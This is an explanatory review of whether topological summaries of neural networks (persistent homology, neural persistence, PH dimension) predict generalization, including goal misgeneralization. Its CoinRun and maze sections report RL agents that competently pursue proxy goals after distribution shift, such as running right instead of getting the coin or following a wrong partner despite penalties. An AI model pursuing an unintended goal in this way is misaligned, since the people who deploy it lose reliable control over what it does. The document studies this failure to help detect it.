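# Can topological summaries of neural networks predict how learned goals generalize out of distribution?

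## What do topological summaries measure, and what would they have to predict?

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a set of data points, including how many separate clumps they form and whether they close into rings or surround a hollow. Its main tool is persistent homology, which Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian introduced in 2002. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Persistent homology can reduce a network with millions of weights to a few numbers about its shape, called topological summaries, and several studies report that these numbers correlate with how well the network does on new data.

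A more demanding use of topological summaries would be to warn that a network has learned a rule or goal other than the one its designers intended. Such a network can do well on every training example and go wrong only when circumstances change. It isn't obvious that a network's shape holds any information about which rule or goal it has learned.

### Points, a threshold and a barcode

Persistent homology starts from a finite set of points and a distance between each pair. As a threshold t grows from zero, an edge joins any two points whose distance is at most t. Three points with all three edges between them form a filled triangle, four points with all six edges form a solid tetrahedron, and so on for larger groups. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t. It is the most common choice for sets of points, according to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*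 (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023).

At any one scale there are things to count. H0 concerns connected components, H1 concerns loops that no filled triangles close off, and H2 and upwards concern cavities of higher dimension. The counts at a fixed scale are the Betti numbers. Persistent homology adds the bookkeeping across scales: it follows each component or loop from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it vanishes. Draw a horizontal bar between those two thresholds for each feature and you have a barcode. (Many papers plot the same pairs of numbers as dots in a plane and call that a persistence diagram. The information is identical.)

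For example, a square with sides of length 2 has diagonals of length 2√2, about 2.83. Below t = 2 no edges join its four corners, so there are four components and four H0 bars, all starting at 0. At t = 2 all four sides are added as edges. Three of them are enough to connect the corners, and each of those three merges two components and ends one bar. So three H0 bars run from 0 to 2, and the fourth never ends, because one component remains at every later scale.

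The remaining side joins two corners that are already connected, so it closes a loop. (The number of independent loops in a graph is edges minus points plus components, which here is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.) Nothing fills the loop yet, because any three corners include a diagonal pair, which is still too far apart to be joined. At about t = 2.83, both diagonals, all four triangles and the tetrahedron appear, and the triangles fill the loop. H1 therefore has a single bar, from 2 to about 2.83. *Topological data analysis and clustering* (Panagopoulos, 2022) works through the same figure with side 1 and gets half of each number.

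Papers differ in how the threshold relates to the distance at which two points are joined, so anyone comparing bar lengths across papers has to check the convention first. *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* (2026) joins two points when their distance is at most twice the threshold. Under that rule, the square of side 2 has H0 bars ending at 1 and a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41.

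*A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) shows that the H0 part of persistent homology amounts to single-linkage clustering. This procedure, which is older than the term "persistent homology", repeatedly merges whichever two clusters have the closest pair of members. In one of the paper's examples, three points lie at distances 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 from each other. Two of them merge at 0.4, the third joins at 0.6, and the distance of 0.7 has no effect. The lengths of the finite H0 bars therefore add up to the length of the shortest tree of edges that connects all the points. A study that reports only H0 has measured how tightly the points cluster but has not measured holes.

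Practitioners usually read long bars as real structure and short ones as noise. Panagopoulos placed 100 random points in each of two unit squares about 5.7 apart. As expected for two clusters, he got many short H0 bars, one bar that reached almost to 6, and one that never ended.

### From a barcode to a number

Barcodes from two networks will generally have different numbers of bars, which makes them awkward to put into a regression, so researchers reduce them to single numbers. *Topological Data Analysis for Object Data* (2018) defines a bar's persistence as its length, death minus birth. Total persistence is the sum of the lengths of all finite bars, which for the square is 6 in H0 and 0.83 in H1. Mean lifetime is the average length, 2 in H0 and 0.83 in H1. Persistence entropy measures how evenly the length is spread over the bars. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is bar i's share of the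 total length. The square's three equal H0 bars give log 3, about 1.10, the highest value three bars can have. If one bar were much longer than the others, the entropy would be close to zero. Betti numbers depend on a choice of scale. At t = 2.5, the square has one component and one loop.

Enlarging the square to side 20 multiplies total persistence and mean lifetime by ten and leaves the entropy unchanged, while the Betti numbers at t = 2.5 change to four components and no loop. So several of these summaries measure size at least as much as shape. This is a problem in neural networks because choices such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) can change both the size of the weights and activations and how well the network performs. A correlation between total persistence and performance may then be due entirely to the learning rate, a confounder, and not to shape.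 Total persistence also usually grows with the number of points, because n points have n − 1 finite H0 bars. The PH dimension, a summary from the theory of training paths, is designed to use this growth.

The best-known theoretical guarantee for these summaries is stability. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) describes this roughly as the property that the diagram does not change too much if the data change slightly. More exactly, suppose noise changes each distance between points by at most η. Then one can pair the old bars with the new ones so that no endpoint moves by more than η and any unpaired bar is at most 2η long. The bottleneck distance between two barcodes is the largest endpoint shift under the best such pairing.

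Stability limits how far each bar can move, but total persistence adds up all the bars, so with 1,000 points the H0 total can change by as much as 999η. In high dimensions, η itself becomes large. For example, noise of size 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves a point by about 0.64. Stability also doesn't prevent quite different data from having the same barcode. In Mémoli and Singhal's three-point example, increasing the 0.7 distance to 0.9 changes the triangle but not the barcode.

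### What counts as a point in a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. Because a network is not itself a set of points, researchers must choose what the points are before applying persistent homology. They have applied it to at least five objects built from networks.

| Object | A point is | The distance is |
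|---|---|---|
| Activation cloud | one input, as the list of activations it produces in a layer | usually the straight-line distance between two lists |
| Graph of neuron correlations | one neuron | small if two neurons' activations rise and fall together over many inputs, e.g. 1 minus the absolute correlation |
| Weight graph | one neuron | small if a strong weight connects two neurons, infinite if no weight does |
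| Training path | the complete set of weights at one training step | the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, or the difference in the errors they make on the training examples |
| Loss landscape | one possible set of weights | replaced by a height, the loss (the size of the network's error) |

For the loss landscape, one takes all the sets of weights whose loss is at most t, rather than joining nearby points as with the other objects. As t rises, a new component appears at the bottom of each valley, and two components merge at the pass between them.

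Because of these choices, two papers can both report "the topology of the network" and have measured objects with very little in common. For weight graphs, Ballester and colleagues note that there is no canonical distance from a neuron to itself, and they list several conventions for when to add a neuron to the filtration, each with its own barcode. An activation cloud depends on which inputs are run through the network. A weight graph needs no inputs, but it doesn't show which connections those inputs actually use.

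### Three things to predict

The word "generalization" covers at least three outcomes that a summary might forecast.

The most common prediction target in this literature is the generalization gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same distribution. A classifier that gets 99% of its training images right and 91% of new images from the same source has a gap of 8 percentage points.

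We may also want predictions under distribution shift, when new data come from a different source than the training data, such as photographs from a different hospital. These data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), as opposed to in-distribution (ID). The aim may be to predict accuracy after the shift or just to flag an input as unfamiliar.

The last outcome is which goal or rule the model follows after the shift. A score for how well the model performs may not identify that goal or rule. The standard example comes from a video game.

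### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right, beyond moving and stationary obstacles. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Software can generate a practically unlimited number of levels, so an agent can't succeed just by memorizing them.

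In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. In the test levels, they moved the coin to a random spot the agent could reach and changed nothing else. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, sometimes bumping into the coin on the way. The reward contained no mistake, but "get the coin" and "get to the far right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the training data didn't favor either goal. The 2022 version of the work, with Langosco as first author, named this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

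How often the agent gets the coin turns out to be a treacherous number. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which looks like partial success. But a script that just cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it in 55.50%. The authors think it plausible that the other 3.63 points come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, and they show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. (They work mostly on a commercial remedy for the problem, and they score levels differently from the original experiment, so the percentages don't carry over to it.)

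In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, which may be the neatest control. Their agent, which had the standard training, earned nearly as much reward as when it could see the coin, so it had been hitting coins by accident.

Small changes to the training levels had large effects. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, then counted how often the agent died or got stuck in the test and how often it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Reaching the end without the coin became rarer as the share of random coins grew, and 2% was enough to cut it to roughly a third. Dying and getting stuck became, if anything, more common. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere, on average over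 ten training runs with different random seeds. That's encouraging, but whoever designs the training has to know to vary the coin's position.

Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to "go right" because it is such a simple pattern of actions. They also built a maze in which the agent could not choose by position. An agent trained to find a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always chose the star, which matched the original gem in color but not shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained maze agents on colored shapes, but found that shape tended to influence the choice more strongly than color. Both groups trained image-processing networks with the same algorithm, so what an agent pursues after the shift evidently depends on details that can't be inferred from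 the task description.

### Competent failures and incompetent ones

After a shift, a model can fail because it becomes incompetent (a capability failure) or because it competently pursues the wrong goal (a goal failure). Shah and colleagues show both in one three-dimensional environment, where an agent has to visit colored spheres in a particular order and can learn the order by following a partner that knows it. With its view turned upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. With a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows expertly and is penalized repeatedly, although it can observe the penalties. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, so the goal failure was worse than the capability failure.

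Their definition makes the distinction precise and does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting, it has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one. A model counts as having a capability if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well. In one example, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities that it had to ask the user about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering. The definition doesn't require the model to contain any internal representation of a goal, so there may be no separate goal to find in the shape of the activations.

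A learned goal can also lie somewhere between two candidate goals. Another of their agents learned to collect apples, and shields against monsters, in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected more of them than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected apples.

### Why success on one target does not carry over

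Suppose three CoinRun agents do equally well in training and on new levels with the coin at the far right. One goes for the coin, one runs to the right, and one has learned to play only levels that look like the training levels and gets lost when the coin moves. Their generalization gaps are the same, so a perfect predictor of the gap couldn't distinguish them. Once the coin moves, a perfect predictor of reward would pick out the coin-seeker, but the other two could easily earn the same reward, one because it runs past coins and the other because it gets lost. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not distinguish any of the agents, because a coin in the middle of the level is new to all three.

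Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn the first half of this into a theorem. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal (reach the right-hand end) is also a best way of pursuing the true goal (get the coin). Training on such levels never penalizes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pursues the proxy perfectly. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the reward is scaled so that the return on each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level then loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so at most α on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training may settle on this policy. If a fraction β of the levels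 in deployment are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each of those, the policy's average loss can exceed βC.

The theorem covers what can happen but leaves out the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to learn some solutions over others). Those biases may well make the true goal the likelier result, as they seem to have done in CoinRun when the coin was placed randomly in a few percent of levels. This leaves room for topological summaries of a network's internals, which could in principle differ between two agents that behave identically in training. Showing that they do would take separate evidence, because a correlation with the generalization gap doesn't establish it.

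Success at predicting the easier targets can even be misleading. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model helps the agent make fewer mistakes in new situations, but if the second is systematically biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes. A topological summary could correctly identify that this agent's skills carry over to new situations without revealing anything about its aims.

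Shah and colleagues concede that their concept does not predict in advance which goal training will produce. Brown and Young treat this as a prediction problem, and their experiments show how such predictions could be scored. They trained 108 agents to seek particular colored shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in sequence. They then tested every agent in mazes containing 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, though nothing in the training forced the agents to be this consistent. So, at least in small mazes, researchers can measure an agent's goal after the shift and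 could directly test whether a topological summary computed beforehand on the trained agent predicts it.

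## Does the topology of activations and weights predict performance on familiar data?

The best-known studies of topology and performance on familiar data date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly concern image classifiers that are small by current standards. Several reported strong correlations, but these are hard to interpret because few of the studies checked whether a simpler measurement of the same network would have predicted performance as well. Other researchers later found that the variance of the weights works about as well as neural persistence, a topological summary of the weights.

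### From correlated neurons to a predicted gap

The 2023 survey by Ballester and colleagues includes more studies of what happens inside a network's layers than of its inputs, its architecture or its training. Some of these studies start from a graph that links correlated neurons, whether or not the network connects them. In 2019, Ciprian Corneanu and three colleagues counted the loops and cavities in such graphs and used the counts to detect when a network starts to memorize its training examples. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea to derive a formula for the generalization gap.

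An example with four neurons shows how such a formula works. We run all the training images through the network, record each neuron's activation on each image, and compute the correlation between every pair of neurons. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 for neurons 1 and 2, 0.6 for 2 and 3, 0.6 for 3 and 4, −0.5 for 4 and 1, and 0.1 for the other two pairs. If the distance between two neurons is one minus the absolute value of their correlation, the first four edges appear at 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the last two at 0.9. The first three edges connect all four neurons, so H0 has finite bars of length 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The edge at 0.5 closes a loop that isn't filled until the last two edges appear at 0.9, so H1 has one bar, from 0.5 to 0.9.

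A real network has many such loops. Corneanu and colleagues averaged the lengths of their bars, which they called life, and the midpoints of their bars, which they called midlife. (In the example, life is 0.4 and midlife is 0.7.) The predicted gap is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant:

gap ≈ c₁ · life + c₂ · midlife + c₃

The three coefficients come from a regression on networks whose gaps are already known. Subtracting the predicted gap from a new network's training performance gives an estimate of its test performance.

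They tried this on object recognition, facial muscle movement recognition and segmentation (labeling every pixel of an image). The networks ranged from a custom design with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over the image) to standard designs such as VGG16 and ResNet-18. To get a wide range of gaps, they trained at three learning rates and on 30, 50 or 100% of the data, and they kept the networks that scored above 50%. On average, life correlated with the gap at −0.76 and midlife at 0.82. When they left out one sample at a time and predicted it from the rest, their estimates of test performance were off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for segmentation.

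Corneanu and colleagues consider this as accurate as measuring the error on a labeled test set. That is hard to accept, since 10,000 test images measure a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point. The formula's accuracy also varied widely on unfamiliar datasets. When they fitted it only to networks trained on other datasets, its predictions for networks trained on CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 100 classes) were off by 4.8 points for the two-layer design and 22.5 points for the four-layer design.

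The deliberate variation among the networks causes a further problem. A network trained on 30% of the data will usually have a larger generalization gap than one trained on all of it, and its neurons may well be correlated differently too. A barcode could therefore predict the gap just by reflecting the amount of training data, which whoever trained the network already knows. *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2021) added that the method still needs test data to fit the regression.

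### Sampling neurons in larger networks

Finding loops takes a lot of computation because the program must track triangles to determine when a loop fills, and 3,000 neurons can form about 4.5 billion triangles. This limits the calculation to a few thousand neurons, less than 1% of a modern network. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses samples of neurons.

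For each network, they took 2,000 training images and counted how often each neuron had the largest activation. They then drew 3,000 neurons at random, strongly favoring those with high counts. Most neurons have a count of zero, and these share a small leftover probability. At most 2,000 neurons can have a nonzero count, so at least a third of the neurons in every sample have a count of zero. They drew 20 such samples per network, computed H0 and H1 barcodes for each, and combined the results into one set of summaries.

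The networks came from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Its organizers supplied trained networks with a range of gaps, divided into eight tasks. Ballester and colleagues used two of the tasks, one with 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the other with 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers. They fitted a linear regression to half of a task's networks, predicted the gaps of the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated this five times with new splits. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average gap, and negative for predictions worse than that.

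| Predictor | CIFAR-10, 96 networks | House numbers, 54 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex (consistency of internal representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize (robustness to altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn (a different graph of internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The last three rows show the measures of the competition's winning teams, which Ballester and colleagues put through the same regression. Barcodes came second on both tasks, and no other method beat them on both. On CIFAR-10, however, their lead over BrAIn is not statistically significant, and Always Generalize, which uses no topology, is far ahead. The barcode scores also somewhat overstate how well barcodes perform, because the table shows only the best of 33 variants for each task (eleven sets of summaries, each computed for H0, for H1 and for both together). On CIFAR-10,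 the second-best variant scored only 0.43.

The means and standard deviations of the births and deaths predicted best. Summaries that emphasize the longest bars, including persistence entropy, did worse, although short bars are usually treated as noise. Because H0 only measures clustering, the mean of its deaths largely reflects how strongly neurons correlate with their closest neighbors. Ballester and colleagues interpret a high mean as evidence that the neurons have learned many different features. If they are right, an ordinary average of the correlations might predict the gap too, but they compared their summaries only with the competition winners.

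Depth could also account for part of the 0.93, since the barcodes may reveal whether a network has six, nine or twelve convolutional layers. When the gap was plotted against the barcode summaries, the networks clustered by number of layers, and the paper notes that depth strongly influences the gap. But depth can't explain the whole result, because among networks of equal depth, higher and less scattered deaths still went with smaller gaps. A regression that included depth would have shown how much the barcode adds.

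### How trained networks simplify a class

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) gave an intuitive explanation of why shape might be related to performance by following each class's cloud of activations through a network. They built three artificial datasets, each with two classes tangled together: nine disks sitting in the holes of a larger disk, nine pairs of interlocked rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. They trained networks of four to ten layers to separate the classes, with 30 to 46 networks for each combination of dataset and design, and computed the Betti numbers of each class after every layer.

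Layers stretch and shrink the point cloud, which would distort any summary based on straight-line distance. Naitzat and colleagues avoided this by joining each point to its nearest neighbors (14 or 35 of them, depending on the dataset) and measuring distance as the number of steps between points in that graph. They chose the number of neighbors and the scale that gave the correct Betti numbers for the original data, then kept both settings for every layer.

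In nearly every case, each class ended as a single component with no holes. For instance, one small network learned to recognize five disks in a square. The disks formed five components at the input, then four for several layers, then two and finally one. Most of this simplification happened in the later layers. It was also faster in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, than in those that use the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. ReLU can collapse a whole region to a point. The hyperbolic tangent never maps two different numbers to the same one, except through rounding in the computer, so Naitzat and colleagues argue that it changes topology only with difficulty. (Weights can merge points as well, for example when a layer has fewer neurons than the one before.)

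This describes successful networks well, but it does not predict success. Naitzat and colleagues deliberately kept only networks with perfect training accuracy and an error of about 0.01% on new data, which left no differences in generalization to explain. Some simplification also follows from fitting the data. The last step of these networks separates the classes with a flat boundary, and thorough training pushes the two classes to opposite ends of the output, so a network that had only memorized its training points would also gather them into two clumps.

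*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, a paper from August 2026, adapts the procedure to another type of network, using artificial data and the digit 0 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Like the original, it measures how much each layer simplifies a single class, which is a separate question from whether the simplification extends to unfamiliar inputs.

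### Neural persistence

*Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) uses a network's weights rather than its activations. It treats each layer as a graph that joins every neuron on the layer's input side to every neuron on its output side. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the network, so all strengths lie between 0 and 1.

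The threshold starts at 1 and falls, so the strongest connections enter first. Every neuron begins as its own component. When a connection of strength w merges two components, one bar ends with length 1 − w. Neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squared bar lengths. In a layer with two inputs, two outputs and connection strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the three strongest connections link all four neurons, so the weakest has no effect. The bars have lengths 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and neural persistence is √(0.25 + 0.36), about 0.78. (Some versions add 1 under the root for the component that never ends.) Dividing each layer's value by the largest possible value for a layer of that size and averaging over the layers gives one number for the network.

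Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. A network trained for too long may start to memorize its training data, so practitioners usually hold back some data as a validation set and stop when the loss on it no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which frees the held-back data for training. They compared the two rules under 625 settings on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On average, their rule stopped training about half an epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier and lowered accuracy by 0.08%.

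The topological rule did less well elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by almost 10% in some settings, but in others training ran up to 15 epochs longer than under the validation rule, out of a maximum of 80. When applied to a convolutional layer, the topological rule lowered accuracy by up to 4% and never improved on the validation rule.

The stopping rule uses changes in neural persistence during one training run. Rieck and colleagues found that the level of neural persistence is a poor guide to how well a network performs. They set the starting weights of some small networks so that neural persistence was about 0.90 before training, compared with 0.38 for the usual starting weights. Both kinds of network were then about 10% accurate, the same as guessing among ten classes. After training, networks with neural persistence between 0.90 and 0.95 had validation accuracies from 9.8%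 to 86.3%.

They did try some simpler stopping rules. One used the overall size of the weights and never triggered, which they took as evidence that neural persistence captures something hidden among the individual weights. Another used the training loss. In tests with reduced training data or scrambled labels, it reached similar test accuracy with shorter training on average, except when there was very little data. (They advise against it in general because it depends on the batch size, the number of examples per training step.)

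### The variance of the weights

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) found a simple statistic that did work. On each of three datasets, they trained 20 networks for each of 24 designs, then shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps all the values, and therefore their variance, but destroys the pattern of which neurons have strong connections. If neural persistence measures that pattern, shuffling should change the neural persistence score.

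Shuffling the weights changed neural persistence considerably in linear classifiers, which have only one layer of weights. In deeper networks, shuffling usually mattered in the first layer, where the weights attach to particular pixels. In all later layers, statistical tests found no difference between the original and shuffled weights, and neural persistence mostly changed by less than 0.02, about as much as it varies between training runs with different starting weights.

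The definition helps explain this, because the connections that end the bars are mainly the strongest ones of individual neurons. If strong connections don't concentrate on particular neurons, the typical strength of a neuron's best connection depends mostly on how widely the weights are spread. Girrbach and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between neural persistence and the logarithm of the weights' variance in deeper networks. Using the variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training added two epochs on average and gave slightly higher test accuracy. The variance also distinguished networks trained with and without common techniques against overfitting about as well as neural persistence did.

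So in the later layers of a deep network, neural persistence is roughly an expensive way to compute a variance. Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, with two changes:

- They standardize the weights of each layer, by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes most of the influence of the variance.
- They look at paths through the whole network. A path is as strong as its weakest connection, and the link between an input and an output is as strong as the best path between them. They then compute the bars as before, but from this single table of links.

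Deep graph persistence does not follow the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to assess generalization, or even whether training has converged, from the weights alone.

They had more success when they combined the weights with the activations for particular images and used the result to detect corrupted images. Given 100 CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, their method detected the corruption in 51% of tests, compared with 31% for an older method based on neural persistence. It was weaker on rotated and zoomed images. Much of the gain came from standardizing the layers. On batches of 100 noisy MNIST digits, the old method detected the corruption in 37% of tests, the old method with standardized layers in 75%, and the full new method in 79%.

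A topological summary should therefore outperform simple statistics of the same object before anyone credits its success to topology. For weights, the obvious comparison is their variance, and for a graph of neuron correlations, it is the average correlation. Rieck and colleagues were right to try the size of the weights, but another simple statistic might succeed where that one failed.

### Homological convergence and a counter

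Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues also hoped to replace the validation set. They turned the weights into a directed graph, reversing the edge when a weight was negative, and computed the graph's barcode up to H3 after every training step. They measured the distance between each barcode and the previous one. These distances should shrink as the network settles, which they call homological convergence.

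They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Reuters news articles. In further runs on the two CIFAR datasets, they placed the trainable layers on top of convolutional layers they had already trained and frozen. For each problem they varied the layer size, the number of classes, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training) and the order of the inputs, with five values of each and five random seeds per setting.

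The correlation between the accumulated movement of the barcode and validation accuracy averaged 0.89 on MNIST, 0.84 on CIFAR-100, 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on Reuters. With frozen convolutional layers, it fell to 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on CIFAR-10. The authors nevertheless write that all the averages exceed 0.8. They also write that one of their two ways of measuring the movement gave clearer results, but the table lists figures for both that are identical to four decimals, so one column may have been copied by mistake.

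Even the high correlations mean little, because accumulated movement can only go up, and validation accuracy usually goes up during training too. Each correlation is based on 20 points. If accuracy closes 18% of the remaining distance to its ceiling in each epoch, its correlation with the epoch number over 20 epochs is 0.90. Counting epochs would then do as well as the barcode on MNIST, and it would take almost no computing. The experiments took a week on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

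Correlations were low, though, when the network failed to learn properly, for instance because its layers were tiny or the learning rate was very high. Someone monitoring training would most need a warning in these cases. The correlations also concern the rise of accuracy within a run, so they don't show that the method could identify which of two finished networks has the smaller gap.

### A recent result with 50 networks

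*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports a test across finished networks, though it uses the loss landscape instead of the weights or activations themselves. It covers 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each one, the experimenters sampled the landscape around the final weights and computed total persistence. The fitted line is

gap = 0.12 − 0.034 × total persistence

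with an R² of 0.82, so each extra unit of total persistence goes with a gap that is 3.4 percentage points smaller.

The networks differed in learning rate, batch size and augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), any of which could be a confounder. Learning rate is a particularly serious concern in studies of training paths. Augmentation can shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, because it makes the training images harder to fit and usually improves accuracy on new ones. The paper's figures fit that pattern. Networks with high persistence reached 95% in training and 94% in testing, while those with low persistence reached 99% and 91%, so training accuracy alone would have distinguished the two groups.

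## Do the theorems about training paths hold up in experiments?

Work on training paths began with theorems, whereas most of the summaries in the previous section, such as neural persistence, began as measurements that researchers then tried to link to performance. The theorems put an upper limit on the generalization gap that depends on the shape of the path the weights follow during training. Most of these limits contain a term that nobody knows how to compute for real networks, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a path's shape predicts the gap. It often does when they vary the learning rate and batch size. But part of the correlation disappears once they control for the learning rate, and in some tests the relationship is the opposite of the predicted one.

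### From counting weights to measuring paths

Learning theory traditionally uses the size of the set of networks that training could have produced to limit the gap between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, give the usual estimate of this limit as √(d/n) for d weights and n training examples. With 300,000 weights and 60,000 images, this is √5, or about 2.2. A limit of 220 percentage points is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 100. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, say that a more careful calculation wouldn't fix this. They cite a 2019 proof by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter that any such limit over a fixed set of networks must be too loose to rule anything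 out in deep learning, because the set includes networks that memorize noise.

But training visits only a tiny part of that set. At each step, the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on them fastest. A limit that covers only the weights along the training path could be much lower.

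Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved such a limit using fractal dimension. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, but a curve that stays jagged at every magnification can have a dimension in between. They modeled SGD as a continuous-time random process whose path is a fractal, and showed that the path's dimension can replace the number of weights. If the dimension is 5, the rule of thumb gives √(5/60,000), which is less than one percentage point. Their theory also implies that SGD should generalize better when its noise includes occasional very large jumps, because these lower the dimension.

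The proof needed many assumptions, which later papers gradually removed. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) dropped the random-process model and the assumption that the path fills space about equally densely everywhere. It could do so because the PH dimension of any bounded set equals its box-counting dimension, which is based on how many small balls it takes to cover the set.

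Dupuis and colleagues then removed the Lipschitz condition, which requires a fixed limit on how fast the loss can change as the weights move. For deep networks, that limit may be so large that the theorem becomes useless. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by how much their losses differ on each training example, on average, instead of using straight-line (Euclidean) distance. This made the term for the dependence between the path and the data more complicated. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) later provided a general framework with simpler terms of this kind.

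The earlier theorems about fractal paths didn't apply to the training runs on which people had tested them, because a computer takes a finite number of steps and a finite set of points has dimension zero. In *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) proved a generalization bound that holds for any finite number of steps. It uses lifetime sums, the quantities from which one estimates the PH dimension. In 2025, Mario Tuci and colleagues replaced the term for the dependence on the data with a condition that one can at least estimate.

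### Lifetime sums and PH dimension

The α-weighted lifetime sum of a finite set of points is

E_α = sum of (bar length)^α over all finite H0 bars

E₁ is the total persistence in H0, which equals the length of the shortest tree that connects the points. For the square of side 2, E₁ = 6 and E₂ = 12.

The PH dimension describes how fast E_α grows as we sample more points from the same set. On a line segment of length 1, the tree can never be longer than 1, however many points there are. In a square of side 1, neighboring points are roughly 1/√n apart, so n points need a tree of length about n · 1/√n = √n. In a cube, the length grows as n^(2/3). In general, for a set of dimension d that is regular enough, E_α grows as n^((d − α)/d). If we plot log E_α against log n, we get a line with slope m = 1 − α/d, and therefore

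d = α/(1 − m)

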